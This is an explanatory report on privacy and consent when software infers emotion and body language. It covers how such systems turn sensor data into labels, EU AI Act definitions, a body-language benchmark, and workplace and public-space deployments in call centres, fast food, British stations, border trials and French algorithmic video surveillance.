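# Privacy and consent when machines infer emotion and body language at work and in public places

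## From a gesture or a voice to an inferred feeling

Emotion inference software uses signals from a camera, microphone or wearable sensor to draw a conclusion about what a person feels. Most of these signals are nonverbal behaviour, such as posture, gesture, gait, facial movement, gaze and tone of voice. Some systems also measure heart rate or the electrical conductance of the skin. The research field behind these systems is affective computing, which takes its name from a 1997 book by the computer scientist Rosalind Picard. The field has since developed specialties, and *Foundation of Affective Computing & Interaction* (Fu, 2025) has separate chapters on visual signals, voice, brain activity and the electrical activity of heart and muscle.

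The European Commission's February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* mention the use of emotion-inference software in targeted advertising, suicide prevention, monitoring pupils' attention, recruitment, detecting employees' boredom and screening emotions at big events. Such software raises questions of privacy and consent that a shop assistant noticing a cross customer does not, because it can assess everybody in view for as long as the camera runs and record the result.

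Much of the vocabulary comes from the EU's 2024 AI Act, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page lists the Act's definitions. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it. An exposed person here means anyone whose behaviour a system analyses, even if they don't use the system and nobody knows who they are.

### The chain from sensor to action

Inferring a feeling starts with a sensor, often a camera or microphone installed for another purpose. Laboratories use more elaborate equipment. In *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR*, Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues (2026) wanted to recognise emotions in people wearing virtual-reality headsets, which hide the eyes and brows. They pointed three cameras at the lower face and recorded seven channels of muscle activity through electrodes in a face mask.

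Next the software has to find a person. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells an image-analysis service called Rekognition, and AWS's *FaceDetail* reference lists what the service can return for each face, including a box around the face and a confidence score for whether the box contains a face. With sound, the equivalent step is to split the recording by speaker.

Software then measures the face by locating landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and working out the angle of the head and the direction of gaze. Many researchers translate facial movement into action units, which come from a coding system that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen based on facial anatomy. Action unit 4 is a lowered brow and action unit 12 is a pull at the corners of the lips. Nierula and colleagues list happiness as the emotion that typically goes with action unit 12, but they list anger,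 sadness and fear for action unit 4, so there is ambiguity before any model is applied. For the rest of the body, software tracks key points such as shoulders, elbows and wrists from frame to frame.

Voices can be measured too. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2025) measured pitch, words per minute and silences longer than 600 milliseconds in *Mind the Motions*, a test of how well AI models read body language. They compared each speaker's pace with that speaker's own average, because people who talk fast are not necessarily agitated. This is sensible, but the software then needs a sample of how that person normally talks.

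Cameras and radar can measure a person's pulse without a wristband. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin and changes its colour very slightly, and a camera can detect the change if the light is good and the face is fairly still. Radar can detect the small chest movements that come with breathing and heartbeat by timing how radio waves bounce back. Neither method measures a feeling, since a fast pulse may come from fear or from climbing stairs.

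A trained model turns the measurements into a label. *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, which the US privacy group EPIC addressed to the Dutch data protection authority, explains that the system compares the new face with a large stock of examples already labelled with emotions. What a label means depends on where it came from. In the virtual-reality experiment, 20 volunteers saw the name of an emotion for two seconds and then a photograph of a face expressing it for six. They were told to work themselves into the emotion and show it on their own faces, so "anger" in that dataset means the face a volunteer made when asked for anger.

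The number that comes with a label is also easy to misread. The network in that experiment produces seven raw scores, one for each of six emotions and one for neutral. Networks of this type usually convert raw scores into shares with a function called softmax, which gives label *i* the share exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ), where *z* is the raw score. Raw scores of 2 for anger, 1 for sadness and 0 for the other five become 49% anger, 18% sadness and about 7% for each of the others. The shares always add up to 100%, so some label always ranks highest. The 49% means that anger scored higher than the other six labels, which is not the same as a 49% chance that the person is angry.

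AWS's *Emotion* reference describes a label with a confidence from 0 to 100 and adds that the label is "not a determination of the person's internal emotional state". A person pretending to be sad might still get the label "sad".

The system then stores the label, and a person or another program acts on it. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page, which lists examples for companies trying to classify their systems, includes a call centre that passes angry callers to a human agent and a stadium that sends more security staff to a section where the mood is turning aggressive.

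### Four outputs that are easy to confuse

Take a customer with a lowered brow and a raised voice. Software could report four quite different things about that customer.

A system could report only what anyone can see or hear, such as a lowered brow or a loud voice. AWS's *Smile* reference describes how Rekognition reports a smile separately from any emotion, as a yes or no with a confidence figure. EU law also makes this distinction. The European Commission explains that observing a smile is not emotion recognition, and that a broadcaster counting how often its newsreaders smile at the camera is not using an emotion recognition system.

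If the software concludes from the movement that the customer is angry, that conclusion is an inference, meaning information that a system deduces rather than records. The Commission's guidelines treat it as emotion recognition when a system concludes from a frown, a gesture or a missing smile that an employee is unhappy or angry with customers. Calling the result an "attitude" does not change this. The definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a dashboard camera that watches a driver's eyelids for drowsiness does not count, even if it takes much the same measurements as an emotion recognition system.

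A prediction that the customer is about to hit someone goes further still. The Commission gives the example of a police body camera that flags "aggressive posture" from gait, stance, movement and face to assess whether a person is likely to fight. The AI Act puts emotions and intentions in a single definition, and the Commission classes the camera as an emotion recognition system because it infers anger in the process. Predicting a fight is still worth distinguishing from inferring anger, because later events show whether the fight happened but can't settle whether the person was angry.

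Finally, the software could identify the customer. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), also from the Commission, describe how a system converts features such as the distance between the eyes, a way of walking or a voice into a template, a mathematical representation of what is distinctive about that person, and compares it with templates in a reference database. Biometric identification requires such a database, and the term does not cover police software that follows a suspect from camera to camera by the colour of a jacket. In Rekognition, comparing two faces is a separate operation that produces a similarity score, and AWS recommends that a human review the result before anyone uses it in a decision that affects a person's rights.

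None of these outputs depends on all the others. A system can label a stranger as angry without identifying them, and a passport gate can confirm a traveller's identity without inferring their mood. But the same few seconds of a face or a voice can be used for all four, and a person exposed to the system cannot tell from looking at the camera which of them the deployer has switched on.

### Asking a general-purpose model

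A company that wanted emotion scores used to need a purpose-built product, or labelled faces and someone to train a model on them. It can now get them by giving a general-purpose model a one-sentence instruction. Google's developer documentation shows how to send a recording to its Gemini model with six instructions. Most are routine, such as separating the speakers, adding timestamps, translating and summarising, but the fifth is "Identify the primary emotion: Happy, Sad, Angry, or Neutral."

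The output is a list of segments, each with a speaker, a time, the words and an emotion. In Google's main example, the emotion field is compulsory and has four permitted values, none of which is "cannot tell". "Neutral" is a poor substitute, since it is itself a claim about the speaker. The example also has no confidence field, and the developer gets none of the intermediate measurements, such as landmarks, action units or a pitch curve, to check the label against.

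The same thing is possible live. In a talk on the AI Engineer site, a Google DeepMind speaker described a conversational model that takes in text, voice and vision in real time, and said that Gemini 3 picks up a speaker's emotion and pacing as well as the words. This makes emotion inference harder to spot for anyone trying to limit it, because it need not involve a specialist product with a name, a sales brochure and a purchase order. An office that already pays for automatic meeting transcripts can add emotion labels by adding a line to the request, and the people in the meeting would notice nothing new.

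### What a body-language test asks of a model

In *Mind the Motions*, Lee and colleagues divide the process of inferring a state of mind from a gesture into three stages. Detection means noticing a cue, such as a woman touching her neck. Knowledge means having a list of what the cue might mean. Explanation means choosing among those meanings based on the situation.

The questions tested knowledge of body language without video. A typical question gives the cue "arm crossing" and offers four readings, including enthusiastic celebration and feeling insecure or threatened. The correct answers come from a single book, a 2018 dictionary of body language by Joe Navarro, a former FBI agent. The book covers 407 cues and gives about five possible meanings for each, which suggests that a cue by itself is weak evidence for any one meaning.

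The other stages use a set of 1,022 items built from four-second clips of sitcoms, films and reality television, including *Friends* and *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*. The items cover 222 kinds of cue and 397 states of mind, from boredom-like disinterest to wanting privacy. A model has to identify which cue appears in a clip, or say whether a given cue appears at all. It also has to choose the cue that would fit a gap in a scene. Given a clip, a cue and up to a minute of dialogue, it has to choose the state of mind behind the cue. In the last task, it has to guess the next line.

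The test includes "invalid" cues, which are visible movements with no particular meaning. The right answer for these is that no psychological reading applies. In one case a person was just sitting forward, but OpenAI's o1 model, one of the now dated systems in the study, read it as an intention to show empathy. The models often over-read movements in this way, and they did worse than people at detection and explanation. A test without invalid cues would have missed the over-reading, because the answer to every question would have been a feeling.

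Human annotators set the right answers by watching each clip and choosing the meaning that fitted best, with Navarro's dictionary as their guide. Nobody asked the people on screen what they felt, and many were actors, whose job is to make feelings clear to an audience. Even a perfect score would show only that a model's answers match those of a careful viewer using the dictionary. Lee and colleagues call the dictionary a proxy and acknowledge its sources are mostly Western.

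In their discussion of ethics, they also warn that automatic reading of body language could enable intrusive surveillance, and they ask for attention to consent and privacy, particularly in public spaces and workplaces. They list psychological profiling, manipulation and targeted influence campaigns as further dangers. They do not answer the harder question of what a working consent mechanism would look like in a street or an office.

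### Surveillance, profiling, manipulation and consent

These words need fixed meanings, because people on different sides of the argument stretch them.

Surveillance is the systematic observation of people by someone who wants to manage, protect or control them. A guard watching a row of screens can do it without inferring anything, whereas profiling requires an inference. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018, defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about an individual, and the AI Act uses the same definition. A system that labels an employee "angry" one afternoon has created a minimal profile, which becomes much more detailed if the system stores such labels under the employee's name for a year.

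Manipulation means influencing a person's choice by exploiting a state or weakness in a way that bypasses careful thought. Suppose a telephone sales system waits until a caller sounds worn out before making its most expensive offer. The caller has heard nothing false, but the timing works only because the caller is no longer thinking carefully.

Consent is informed, specific and free agreement that a person can refuse or withdraw without penalty. A sign on the door provides some of the information but meets none of the other conditions. The AI Act defines "informed consent" only for people who take part in real-world tests of AI systems, so for everyone else the idea comes from data protection law.

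The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The GDPR also requires that the data allow unique identification, and this difference affects what a prohibition covers.

### Ten seconds at a service desk

In this example, a phone shop has a camera and a microphone over its service desk. They record ten seconds of a customer disputing a bill and a clerk answering. The shop, which is the deployer, sends the pictures to a cloud service for face analysis and the sound to a general-purpose model. The values below are made up, but the face and speech fields resemble those that AWS and Google document.

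| Data created | About whom | Who holds it | Which output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds of video and sound | Both | The shop, and its cloud suppliers during processing | None yet: a recording |
| Face boxes, landmarks, head angle, gaze direction | Both | The face-analysis supplier computes them; the shop receives them | None yet: measurements |
| Transcript with speakers and times | Both | The speech supplier produces it; the shop receives it | None: words |
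| "Smile: no, 97" | Clerk | The shop | Visible movement |
| "Raised voice" | Customer | The shop | Audible equivalent of a visible movement |
| "Angry, 81" | Customer | The shop | Emotion |
| "Sad, 58" | Clerk | The shop, as employer | Emotion |
| "Confrontation likely" | Customer | The shop and its security contractor | Intention |
| No match with a list of barred customers | Customer | The shop, or the firm that keeps the list | Identity (a search that found nobody) |
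| Clerk's name, from the staff rota | Clerk | The shop, as employer | Identity, without biometrics |
| "One negative interaction" in a monthly summary | Clerk | The shop's personnel system | Emotion, now part of a profile |

The amount of data is larger than it appears from the table. Lee and colleagues sampled their clips at eight frames a second. At that rate, ten seconds of video with two faces in each frame produces 80 frames and 160 face records. A shop that requests every attribute from Rekognition can get up to 17 in each record, including some with little relevance to a phone bill, such as an estimated age range, a predicted gender and whether the person has a beard.

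The rota shows which clerk was at the desk at that hour, so one lookup links the emotion label to a named employee without face matching. The account number likewise identifies the customer. A promise that the system "does not use facial recognition" could be true here and still protect neither of them.

Each item can also be kept for a different length of time. If the shop deletes the video overnight, the line in the clerk's monthly summary stays, but the footage the clerk would need to dispute it is gone.

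## Emotion and behaviour analysis at work

Large employers have been running software on their call-centre agents' voices since at least 2019. It is hard to say how many employers do this, because the usual figures lump all monitoring together. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), an August article taken from the Financial Times, cites the consulting firm Gartner as saying that nearly two-thirds of large US companies monitor their employees in some form. That can mean tracking locations, logging keystrokes, analysing messages or taking screenshots. Keystroke logs show how much somebody types but very little about their mood. Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) lists the tone and pitch of customer calls alongside location and keystrokes per minute as things employers can now observe. The share of companies that infer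 emotions is presumably much smaller than Gartner's two-thirds.

The figures on emotion inference itself mostly describe what is for sale. In *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Interactions, 2025), Nazanin Andalibi of the University of Michigan draws on one analysis of 229 vendors that offer emotion inference for employment and another of 86 patent applications for similar uses. The vendor count doesn't measure how many employers buy the technology, though so many vendors suggests that some do.

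Market forecasts are less useful because they differ so widely. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*, which summarises a feature by the journalist Ellen Cushing, repeats an estimate that the global market will triple to $9 billion by 2030. Andalibi cites a forecast of $446.6 billion by 2032. Two extra years can't explain a fiftyfold difference, so the forecasters must be counting different things. Counting workplace use directly would also be difficult, because only a handful of US states require employers to disclose electronic monitoring, according to Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade*.

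That leaves individual cases, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

### Call centres

The evidence is firmest for call centres. Employers there already record the calls, so they need no new microphone to start scoring voices.

In 2019 about 1,700 agents at Humana Pharmacy, part of a US health insurer, worked with software called Cogito. It analysed the pitch, tone and rhythm of voices on most of their calls and showed the agent advice on screen while the customer was still talking. HotAir's *Machines are training human workers to be more compassionate* (2019) describes some of the alerts. One read "You are speaking faster than usual", beside a picture of a speedometer. Another flagged an extended silence, and a third, the "empathy cue", suggested that the agent was not showing enough empathy.

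Anyone with a stopwatch could check what the first two alerts report. The empathy cue uses pitch and rhythm as evidence of how much concern one person is showing another, which can't be checked by timing.

The insurer MetLife has used similar software for years, which Tech Brew describes as analysing agents' voices for energy, pace and tone. If an agent sounds tired, a coffee cup appears on the screen. EU law does not count fatigue as an emotion, so its limits on emotion recognition can apply to some of the product's alerts but not others.

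In summer 2024, Kaiser Permanente, a health company and the largest private employer in California, began testing an AI tool that attempted to assess empathy and tone on calls to its advice nurses, according to nurses who spoke to The Markup for *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026). The tool also assessed patients' voices, so people calling for medical advice were exposed to it too. A Kaiser spokesperson declined to answer questions about whether anyone had told them.

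The nurses organised a petition, and the tests ended that November. One nurse complained that the software "would grade us wrong all the time". Kaiser has not explained what managers did with the grades. It says only that the tools in its contact centres support quality assurance and that humans review and oversee them.

Union representatives heard that managers might bring the programme back. That would now be harder, because California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a bill at the end of September 2026 that prohibits employers from predicting a worker's emotional state, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026). An employer might still argue that an empathy score describes how a nurse sounds and doesn't predict how she feels. The European Commission's guidelines reject that kind of relabelling, but they don't bind California's courts.

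### Burger King's headset counts words

The evidence so far suggests that Patty, the voice assistant in Burger King's staff headsets, is not emotion AI, although many recent articles on the subject include it.

Patty runs on OpenAI technology. Burger King was testing it in roughly 500 US restaurants early in 2026 and planned to extend it nationwide by the end of the year, according to People Matters. Many of its functions are unrelated to anyone's manner, such as answering staff questions about how to make a menu item and alerting the manager when the drink machine runs low on Diet Coke.

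Patty also detects phrases such as "Welcome to Burger King", "please" and "thank you". The software rates each restaurant by how often staff use them, and managers can see the resulting "friendliness score" on an internal dashboard, according to Notebookcheck, which cites The Verge's interview with Burger King's chief digital officer, Thibault Roux. In the terms used here, Patty analyses words but not nonverbal behaviour. It recognises speech and counts phrases, so a contemptuous "thank you" adds as much to the score as a sincere one.

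Burger King's statements are not entirely consistent. The company told the Associated Press that the purpose is coaching and "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts", as reported in Fortune's *Burger King tests OpenAI powered headsets that will track the friendliness of drive-through workers* (2026). A spokesperson went further with The Guardian, saying the assistant "is not designed to track nor evaluate employees saying specific words or phrases", as quoted in HCAMag's *Burger King tracks employee friendliness in new AI pilot*. That is hard to reconcile with a score based on specific phrases. Perhaps the spokesperson meant that nobody gets an individual score, which would fit Roux's account of a rating for each restaurant.

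The classification could change. Roux has said the company is "iterating on ways to capture the tone of conversations, not just the words". *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, November 2026) still described a system that checks for "please" and "thank you". If tone analysis arrives, it will probably come as a software update to a headset that staff already wear.

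### Meetings, messages and chairs

Office workers have mostly encountered emotion inference as a commercial product. The best-known example is MorphCast, which analyses the faces of people in a meeting, labels their emotions in real time, and has an extension for Zoom. When Cushing tried it during a meeting with her boss, it labelled her generally "amused", "determined" and "interested", and now and then "impatient".

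Cushing was testing the software on herself, so the labels went to her and no decision depended on them. Her experiment shows that the product exists and produces labels, but not how many managers use it on their staff. Her test differs from the use people worry about only in whom the software labels, and the same extension can label everyone else on the call.

Some other products in Cushing's market survey use different signals. Aware, an add-on for the messaging service Slack, monitors employees' chats for "sentiment and toxicity". It analyses what people type, so a law written around faces and voices may not cover it. The furniture maker Framery has tested office chairs with sensors that can measure heart rate and breathing rate and infer nervousness.

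### Job interviews and promotions

In recruitment, an inferred emotion can directly affect a decision, because the recruiter may see the score before anyone has met the candidate. HireVue, a US company that sells a video-interview and screening platform, used to analyse candidates' faces as well as their answers. It announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces.

Other firms still offer the service, including Imentiv AI, a start-up in Cupertino that offers to read emotions from candidates' facial expressions and vocal tones. Employers have used products of this general type, since Andalibi cites interviews with 14 US job seekers who had been through job interviews that included emotion inference. Their accounts can't show how often this happens, and rejected candidates usually can't know whether an emotion score played any part.

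The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) alleges that HireVue and its client Intuit, a software company, denied a promotion to a deaf employee who worked on Intuit's accessibility team. The rejection email included advice to "practice active listening". Both companies dispute the claims.

The case often comes up in discussions of emotion AI, but it should be cited there with care. The Decoder reports an allegation about a screening platform and an unfair outcome, and does not mention a label such as "bored" or "anxious". The case is relevant because "active listening" is a judgement about behaviour, and hearing people tend to judge it by signs that a deaf person may not give in the same way. Software that scored attentiveness from nods, gaze or quick replies would have the same problem, even if it never used the word "emotion".

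### Patents

Patent filings are even weaker evidence, because most patents never become products, as an Irish Times article notes. The article lists patents filed by Microsoft for recording body language and expressions in meetings, by Amazon for tracking emotions through the voice, and by Nvidia for inferring emotions from audio.

Meta's patent application gets the most attention, although it has the least to do with work. 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions, Watches You Take Your Meds* describes a wearable device that would record its owner's voice and surroundings all day. A machine-learning model would then "interpret verbal and nonverbal cues to determine emotional indicators". The stated aim is to suggest workouts that suit the owner's mood. Meta filed the application in December 2025, and the patent office published it on 2 July 2026. A Meta spokesperson said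 the company often files patents for concepts that "may or may not be implemented", a statement that The Next Web (2026) calls standard corporate hedging.

In this design, the owner would wear the device and get the suggestions, and the employer would have no role. But a microphone that runs all day would also pick up colleagues at work who are not Meta customers.

An executive at WeWork, the office-rental company, once suggested putting cameras around its shared offices to track people's moods from their faces, and listening devices to analyse their voices. The company had a prototype, which gave a high score to an uncomfortable smile, but never rolled it out. A list of patents would not have shown that the prototype worked badly, which is a good reason not to treat a filing as proof that a company can do what the filing describes.

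### From a score to a decision about a worker

Companies usually introduce these systems as coaching. A prompt that only the agent sees may be just that, since the agent can ignore it. The system is no longer only coaching when someone else receives a count of the prompts.

The California Federation of Labor Unions says this has already happened. The federation sponsored the California bill, and its letter of support appears in *AB 1883* (2026), the bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The letter concerns software now owned by Verint and used at MetLife and Humana. The federation writes that supervisors receive a report showing which workers got the most suggestions. This is one side's account, since the federation was campaigning for a ban, but the feature it describes is ordinary for management software.

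A raw count of prompts can mislead even if every prompt is correct. Suppose one agent takes 60 calls and gets six prompts, while another takes 30 calls and gets five. The report puts the first agent at the top of the list of people who need help, although the second gets more prompts per call. An agent who handles complaints would presumably also get more prompts than an equally polite one who takes new orders.

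Discipline needs one more thing, which is a threshold. The clearest examples come from general monitoring, where the scores have nothing to do with emotion:

- At Domino's, an app called Drivosity scores delivery trips from 1 to 100, and Wilkins reports that drivers who fall below 85 get a reprimand. Too many low scores can lock a driver out of the app. Since drivers have to use it, a lockout amounts to dismissal.
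- At Amazon's warehouses, handheld scanners track minutes "off task". Workers' filings with the US labour board describe a written warning for 30 such minutes in one day, and possible dismissal for 120 minutes in a day or for 30 minutes on three days within a year. Trips to the bathroom count.
- At UnitedHealth, a health company, social workers received lower marks for keyboard inactivity while they were talking to patients, as a New York Times investigation found in 2022.

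The UnitedHealth case is the most instructive for emotion inference. The software correctly detected that nobody was typing. The mistake was to infer from this that nobody was working, which is the same kind of step as inferring anger from a lowered brow. The social workers could point to a patient who had been on the line, but a worker marked down for sounding cold has no equivalent record.

None of these employers was scoring feelings, and a documented dismissal over an emotion score is much harder to find. But monitoring systems like theirs would need little change to support one. Teramind, a monitoring company with more than 10,000 client companies, lets clients set thresholds for alerts about "toxic communication tone or language" and decide what to do when someone crosses one. This arrangement lets a manager point to the system's alert when disciplining an employee, while the vendor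 can truthfully say that it disciplines nobody.

Employers answer that people remain in charge. At Kaiser, nurses and the company disagree about how that works in practice. Nurses told The Markup that they receive monthly performance scores and that managers summon them to meetings about calls longer than 15 minutes. Kaiser says it does not use average call time to assess performance. If the nurses are right, managers could have used a voice score in those monthly reports and meetings, although nobody has shown that the empathy grades from the 2024 test were used in either.

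Jeffrey Stanton, a professor of information studies at Syracuse University, views cameras that track expressions more favourably than most critics do. He thinks they could be useful so long as employers don't use them for "negative feedback", and that staff would object less if they had a part in the decision. Involving staff seems sound, but avoiding negative feedback is difficult because praise also gives information about the people who don't get it. A manager who uses a friendliness score to pick the employee of the month can also see who scored lowest.

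Business groups opposed the California bill on more practical grounds, because they wanted to keep tools that detect shouting, calls for help or unsafe driving, or that flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Some of these tools don't need to infer emotion. A shouting detector, for example, can work from loudness, whether the person is angry, frightened or calling across a noisy warehouse.

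### Guesses about health and union sympathy

Employers can also draw conclusions unrelated to job performance. The union federation's letter quotes KZero, a company that markets gait recognition, on "identifying health risks in individuals" from the way they walk. KZero suggests that insurers might use the information to set premiums. An employer who bought such a system to control access to a building could also infer which employees might have bad knees or more serious conditions. The committee also describes wearables that count bathroom visits. Frequent visits could suggest a pregnancy or an illness before the worker has told anyone.

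The same wearables record how long people spend in break areas and which employees spend time together. A company could use this data to plan its office layout, or to notice that six people from the night shift have started having lunch with a union organiser.

According to the federation, Perceptyx, which analyses employee surveys and digital focus groups, claimed in its marketing that it could create a "union vulnerability index" to show employers which groups of workers were most likely to unionise. The index would draw on what people write and say in surveys, without needing a camera. It would report on groups, which companies tend to present as the privacy-friendly option, but an employer trying to head off a union could still use it to decide which warehouse to visit first, without knowing how any one person feels.

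## Emotion and behaviour analysis in public places

Unlike most employees, people walking through a station or a shop often don't know who runs the cameras above them, and they have few chances to find out. Much of the evidence on public places therefore comes from freedom-of-information requests, lawsuits and official evaluations.

### Ticket barriers in Britain

In 2022 Network Rail, the publicly owned company that runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure, began trialling AI cameras at its stations. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained documents about the trials through a freedom-of-information request. The group's *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024) reports trials at eight stations, including London Euston and Manchester Piccadilly. Each station had five to seven AI cameras or sensors as of April 2023, according to TechSpot.

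Most of the work concerned safety and maintenance, not emotion. Cameras monitored for trespassers and crowded platforms, and separate sensors checked for slippery floors, overflowing bins and clogged drains. Biometric Update's *UK train stations trial Amazon emotion recognition on passengers* cites 21,990 trespass incidents in 2022–23 that caused 899,522 minutes of delay, or about 41 minutes each.

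The contested part of the trials took place near the ticket barriers. When a passenger crossed a "virtual tripwire", a line that exists only in the software, the system took a photograph and sent it to Rekognition, the Amazon service from the phone-shop example. The system did not use facial recognition to identify anyone, according to Security Today's *UK train stations tested CCTV cameras with emotion recognition tech*, which draws on reporting by WIRED.

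The system recorded each passenger's gender and approximate age. Network Rail wrote in documents quoted in The Independent's *AI cameras used to detect train passengers’ emotions without them knowing* that the analysis could help to "measure satisfaction" and "maximise advertising and retail revenue". It was more tentative about emotion, writing that "potentially the customer emotion metric could be used to measure satisfaction."

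Accounts differ on whether the system inferred emotions. A Network Rail spokesperson told the PA news agency that no emotion analysis took place, according to The Independent's *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions*. But Gregory Butler, chief executive of Purple Transform, a computer-vision company that worked on the trials, told WIRED that the emotion feature was discontinued during the tests and that the system stored no images while the feature was active.

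These statements are hard to reconcile, because a feature has to be in use before it can be discontinued. Perhaps Rekognition returned emotion labels along with age and gender, but nobody at Network Rail looked at the emotion labels. Network Rail could then say it had not analysed emotions, even though the software had inferred them.

The demographic analysis has also ended, according to Railnews (2024), which reports a complaint about alleged breaches of data protection law. There is good evidence that a public body sent images of passengers' faces to a commercial service partly for commercial reasons, but no evidence that it used an emotion score for anything or that any advertisement changed because of one.

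London Underground ran a separate trial at Willesden Green station between October 2022 and September 2023. The original aim was to catch fare dodgers, but the software also looked for crowd movements and for criminal and antisocial behaviour. Assaults proved difficult to detect. Several times a passenger set off an alert by raising an arm, according to a French interior ministry note in an official evaluation published by Vie publique, a government information site. According to the note, police officers also came in outside opening hours to show weapons to the camera, to train the algorithms to recognise them.

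### A lie detector for travellers

In the EU-funded iBorderCtrl project, travellers answered questions from an animated border guard on a screen while software examined their faces for signs of deception. De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's note, describes the project's aim as testing new technologies in controlled border scenarios.

Patrick Breyer, then a German member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's research agency for the project's documents. The agency withheld many of them to protect commercial interests, and Breyer went to court in 2019. The first ruling, by the EU's General Court, forced the agency to release many documents in full or in part, according to Breyer's *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*. The digital-rights network EDRi welcomed the ruling in *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*.

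But the General Court let the agency keep other documents secret. ARTICLE 19's *EU* explains that the court decided the harm to commercial interests outweighed the public interest, partly because the documents concerned the project's early stages. On appeal, the Court of Justice declined to order full disclosure on 7 September 2023.

The court's reasoning gave commercial secrecy more weight before any border service buys a lie detector, which is when outside checks can do the most good. The damage was limited in this case because iBorderCtrl remained a research project, and no border service is known to have adopted its lie detector for routine use.

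### Chinese police forces

Chinese companies have marketed emotion recognition to police forces for years, including for use at checkpoints and in interrogations. A police tender is somewhat better evidence of use than a sales brochure, because it shows that a police force wanted the product. But even a signed contract doesn't show that anyone installed the equipment or that officers act on its results.

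The most direct claim of use dates from May 2021, when an unnamed software engineer told the BBC about installing emotion-detecting cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has detained Uyghurs on a large scale. The engineer gave the BBC photographs of five Uyghur detainees and claimed the authorities had tested the system on them. China's embassy in London did not respond directly to the claim.

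This is serious testimony, but it comes from one person and concerns tests on detainees, so it remains unconfirmed whether Chinese police routinely use emotion labels on people in the street.

### French cameras that look for "events"

France's experiment with algorithmic video surveillance is much better documented, because the law that authorised it in May 2023 also set up a committee to evaluate it. The law let police and transport operators run algorithms on live camera images at large sporting, recreational and cultural events, with the 2024 Paris Olympics in mind. The practical argument was that there are too many cameras for people to watch. SNCF, the national rail operator, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to monitor them.

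A decree limited the software to eight kinds of event:

- an abandoned object
- the presence or use of a weapon
- a person or vehicle moving against the usual direction of traffic
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement
- too many people in one place
- the start of a fire

None of these is an emotion, and several don't necessarily involve a person. The law also banned facial recognition and other biometric techniques, and an alert alone could not justify a decision about anyone.

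Technicians defined what counted as "abnormal" for each camera. They chose which of the eight events were relevant, drew a polygon around the area to watch and set a threshold where one was needed, such as the number of people per square metre above which a crowd was abnormal. They then ran the software on live images without acting on its alerts and adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms.

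The committee reported in early 2025 that the results varied a lot. A camera mounted low in good light was excellent at detecting people who entered a forbidden area, while a camera mounted high up and used to detect abandoned objects made a great many mistakes. Police and other services very rarely intervened because of an alert alone, although the staff who used the software were mostly satisfied with it.

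The software was less useful during the Olympics than at ordinary matches and concerts because so many officers were present that the authorities preferred to rely on them. The French Senate later found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it.

The committee also considered adding fights to the list. It called this a delicate question, because detecting a fight would require the software to analyse behaviour. Software can detect a person in a forbidden area from their location alone, but it can tell a fight from a hug only by interpreting how people move.

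Police elsewhere have been less hesitant. In 2023 Hamburg began a three-month trial in Hansaplatz square of software that registers patterns of movement considered typical of crime. The software did not use facial recognition. In late 2024 the Antwerp police announced cameras that would recognise violent behaviour, as part of an EU-subsidised project to protect the Jewish community. The police planned to introduce the cameras in 2025, but the announcement is not evidence that they are running or that they work.

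### The law in France since August 2026

The French experiment was due to end in March 2025. Parliament extended it to 2027, and a security law known as RIPOST has now extended it to 2030. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, upheld most of RIPOST on 14 August 2026, as reported in RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026).

RIPOST also extends the experiment beyond events and the places around them. Authorities can now use the software in and around buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, whether permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior ministry decides which places qualify. It had not yet published the list when La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group that campaigns against the technology, reviewed the law in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that September.

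The group says permits can now last three months and authorities can renew them for as long as the threat persists, which it expects to mean almost permanent surveillance in practice. The fear is reasonable, because authorities have already considered Taylor Swift concerts and Paris Saint-Germain matches risky enough to justify the software. A version of the bill passed by the Sénat went further, allowing the software to run in permanently exposed places for as long as the underlying camera permit lasted.

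Outside the experiment, French law is strict even about modest uses. The city of Nice wanted software to detect cars parked illegally outside schools and alert the municipal police. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled against the city in its *Nice* decision, which DDG's *France Tightens the Legal Framework for Algorithmic Video Surveillance* (2026) dates to 30 January 2026. The law allows cameras in public places but does not mention algorithms that analyse their images automatically, and the court held that this omission did not amount to permission.

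### Shops that watch for theft

The best-known product for flagging behaviour in French shops comes from Veesion, a Paris start-up. Its software analyses security-camera footage for gestures such as putting an item in a pocket. When it detects one, it sends a clip through an app to the shop owner or a guard, who decides whether it shows a theft, according to TNW's *US shoplifting ‘epidemic’ sparks demand for French AI cameras* (2025). Veesion had raised €38 million to expand in the United States. At the time, the company said its software was in 5,000 shops across Europe, Canada and the US, according to NDTV's *This AI Tech Catches Shoplifters Before They Even Steal Anything*.

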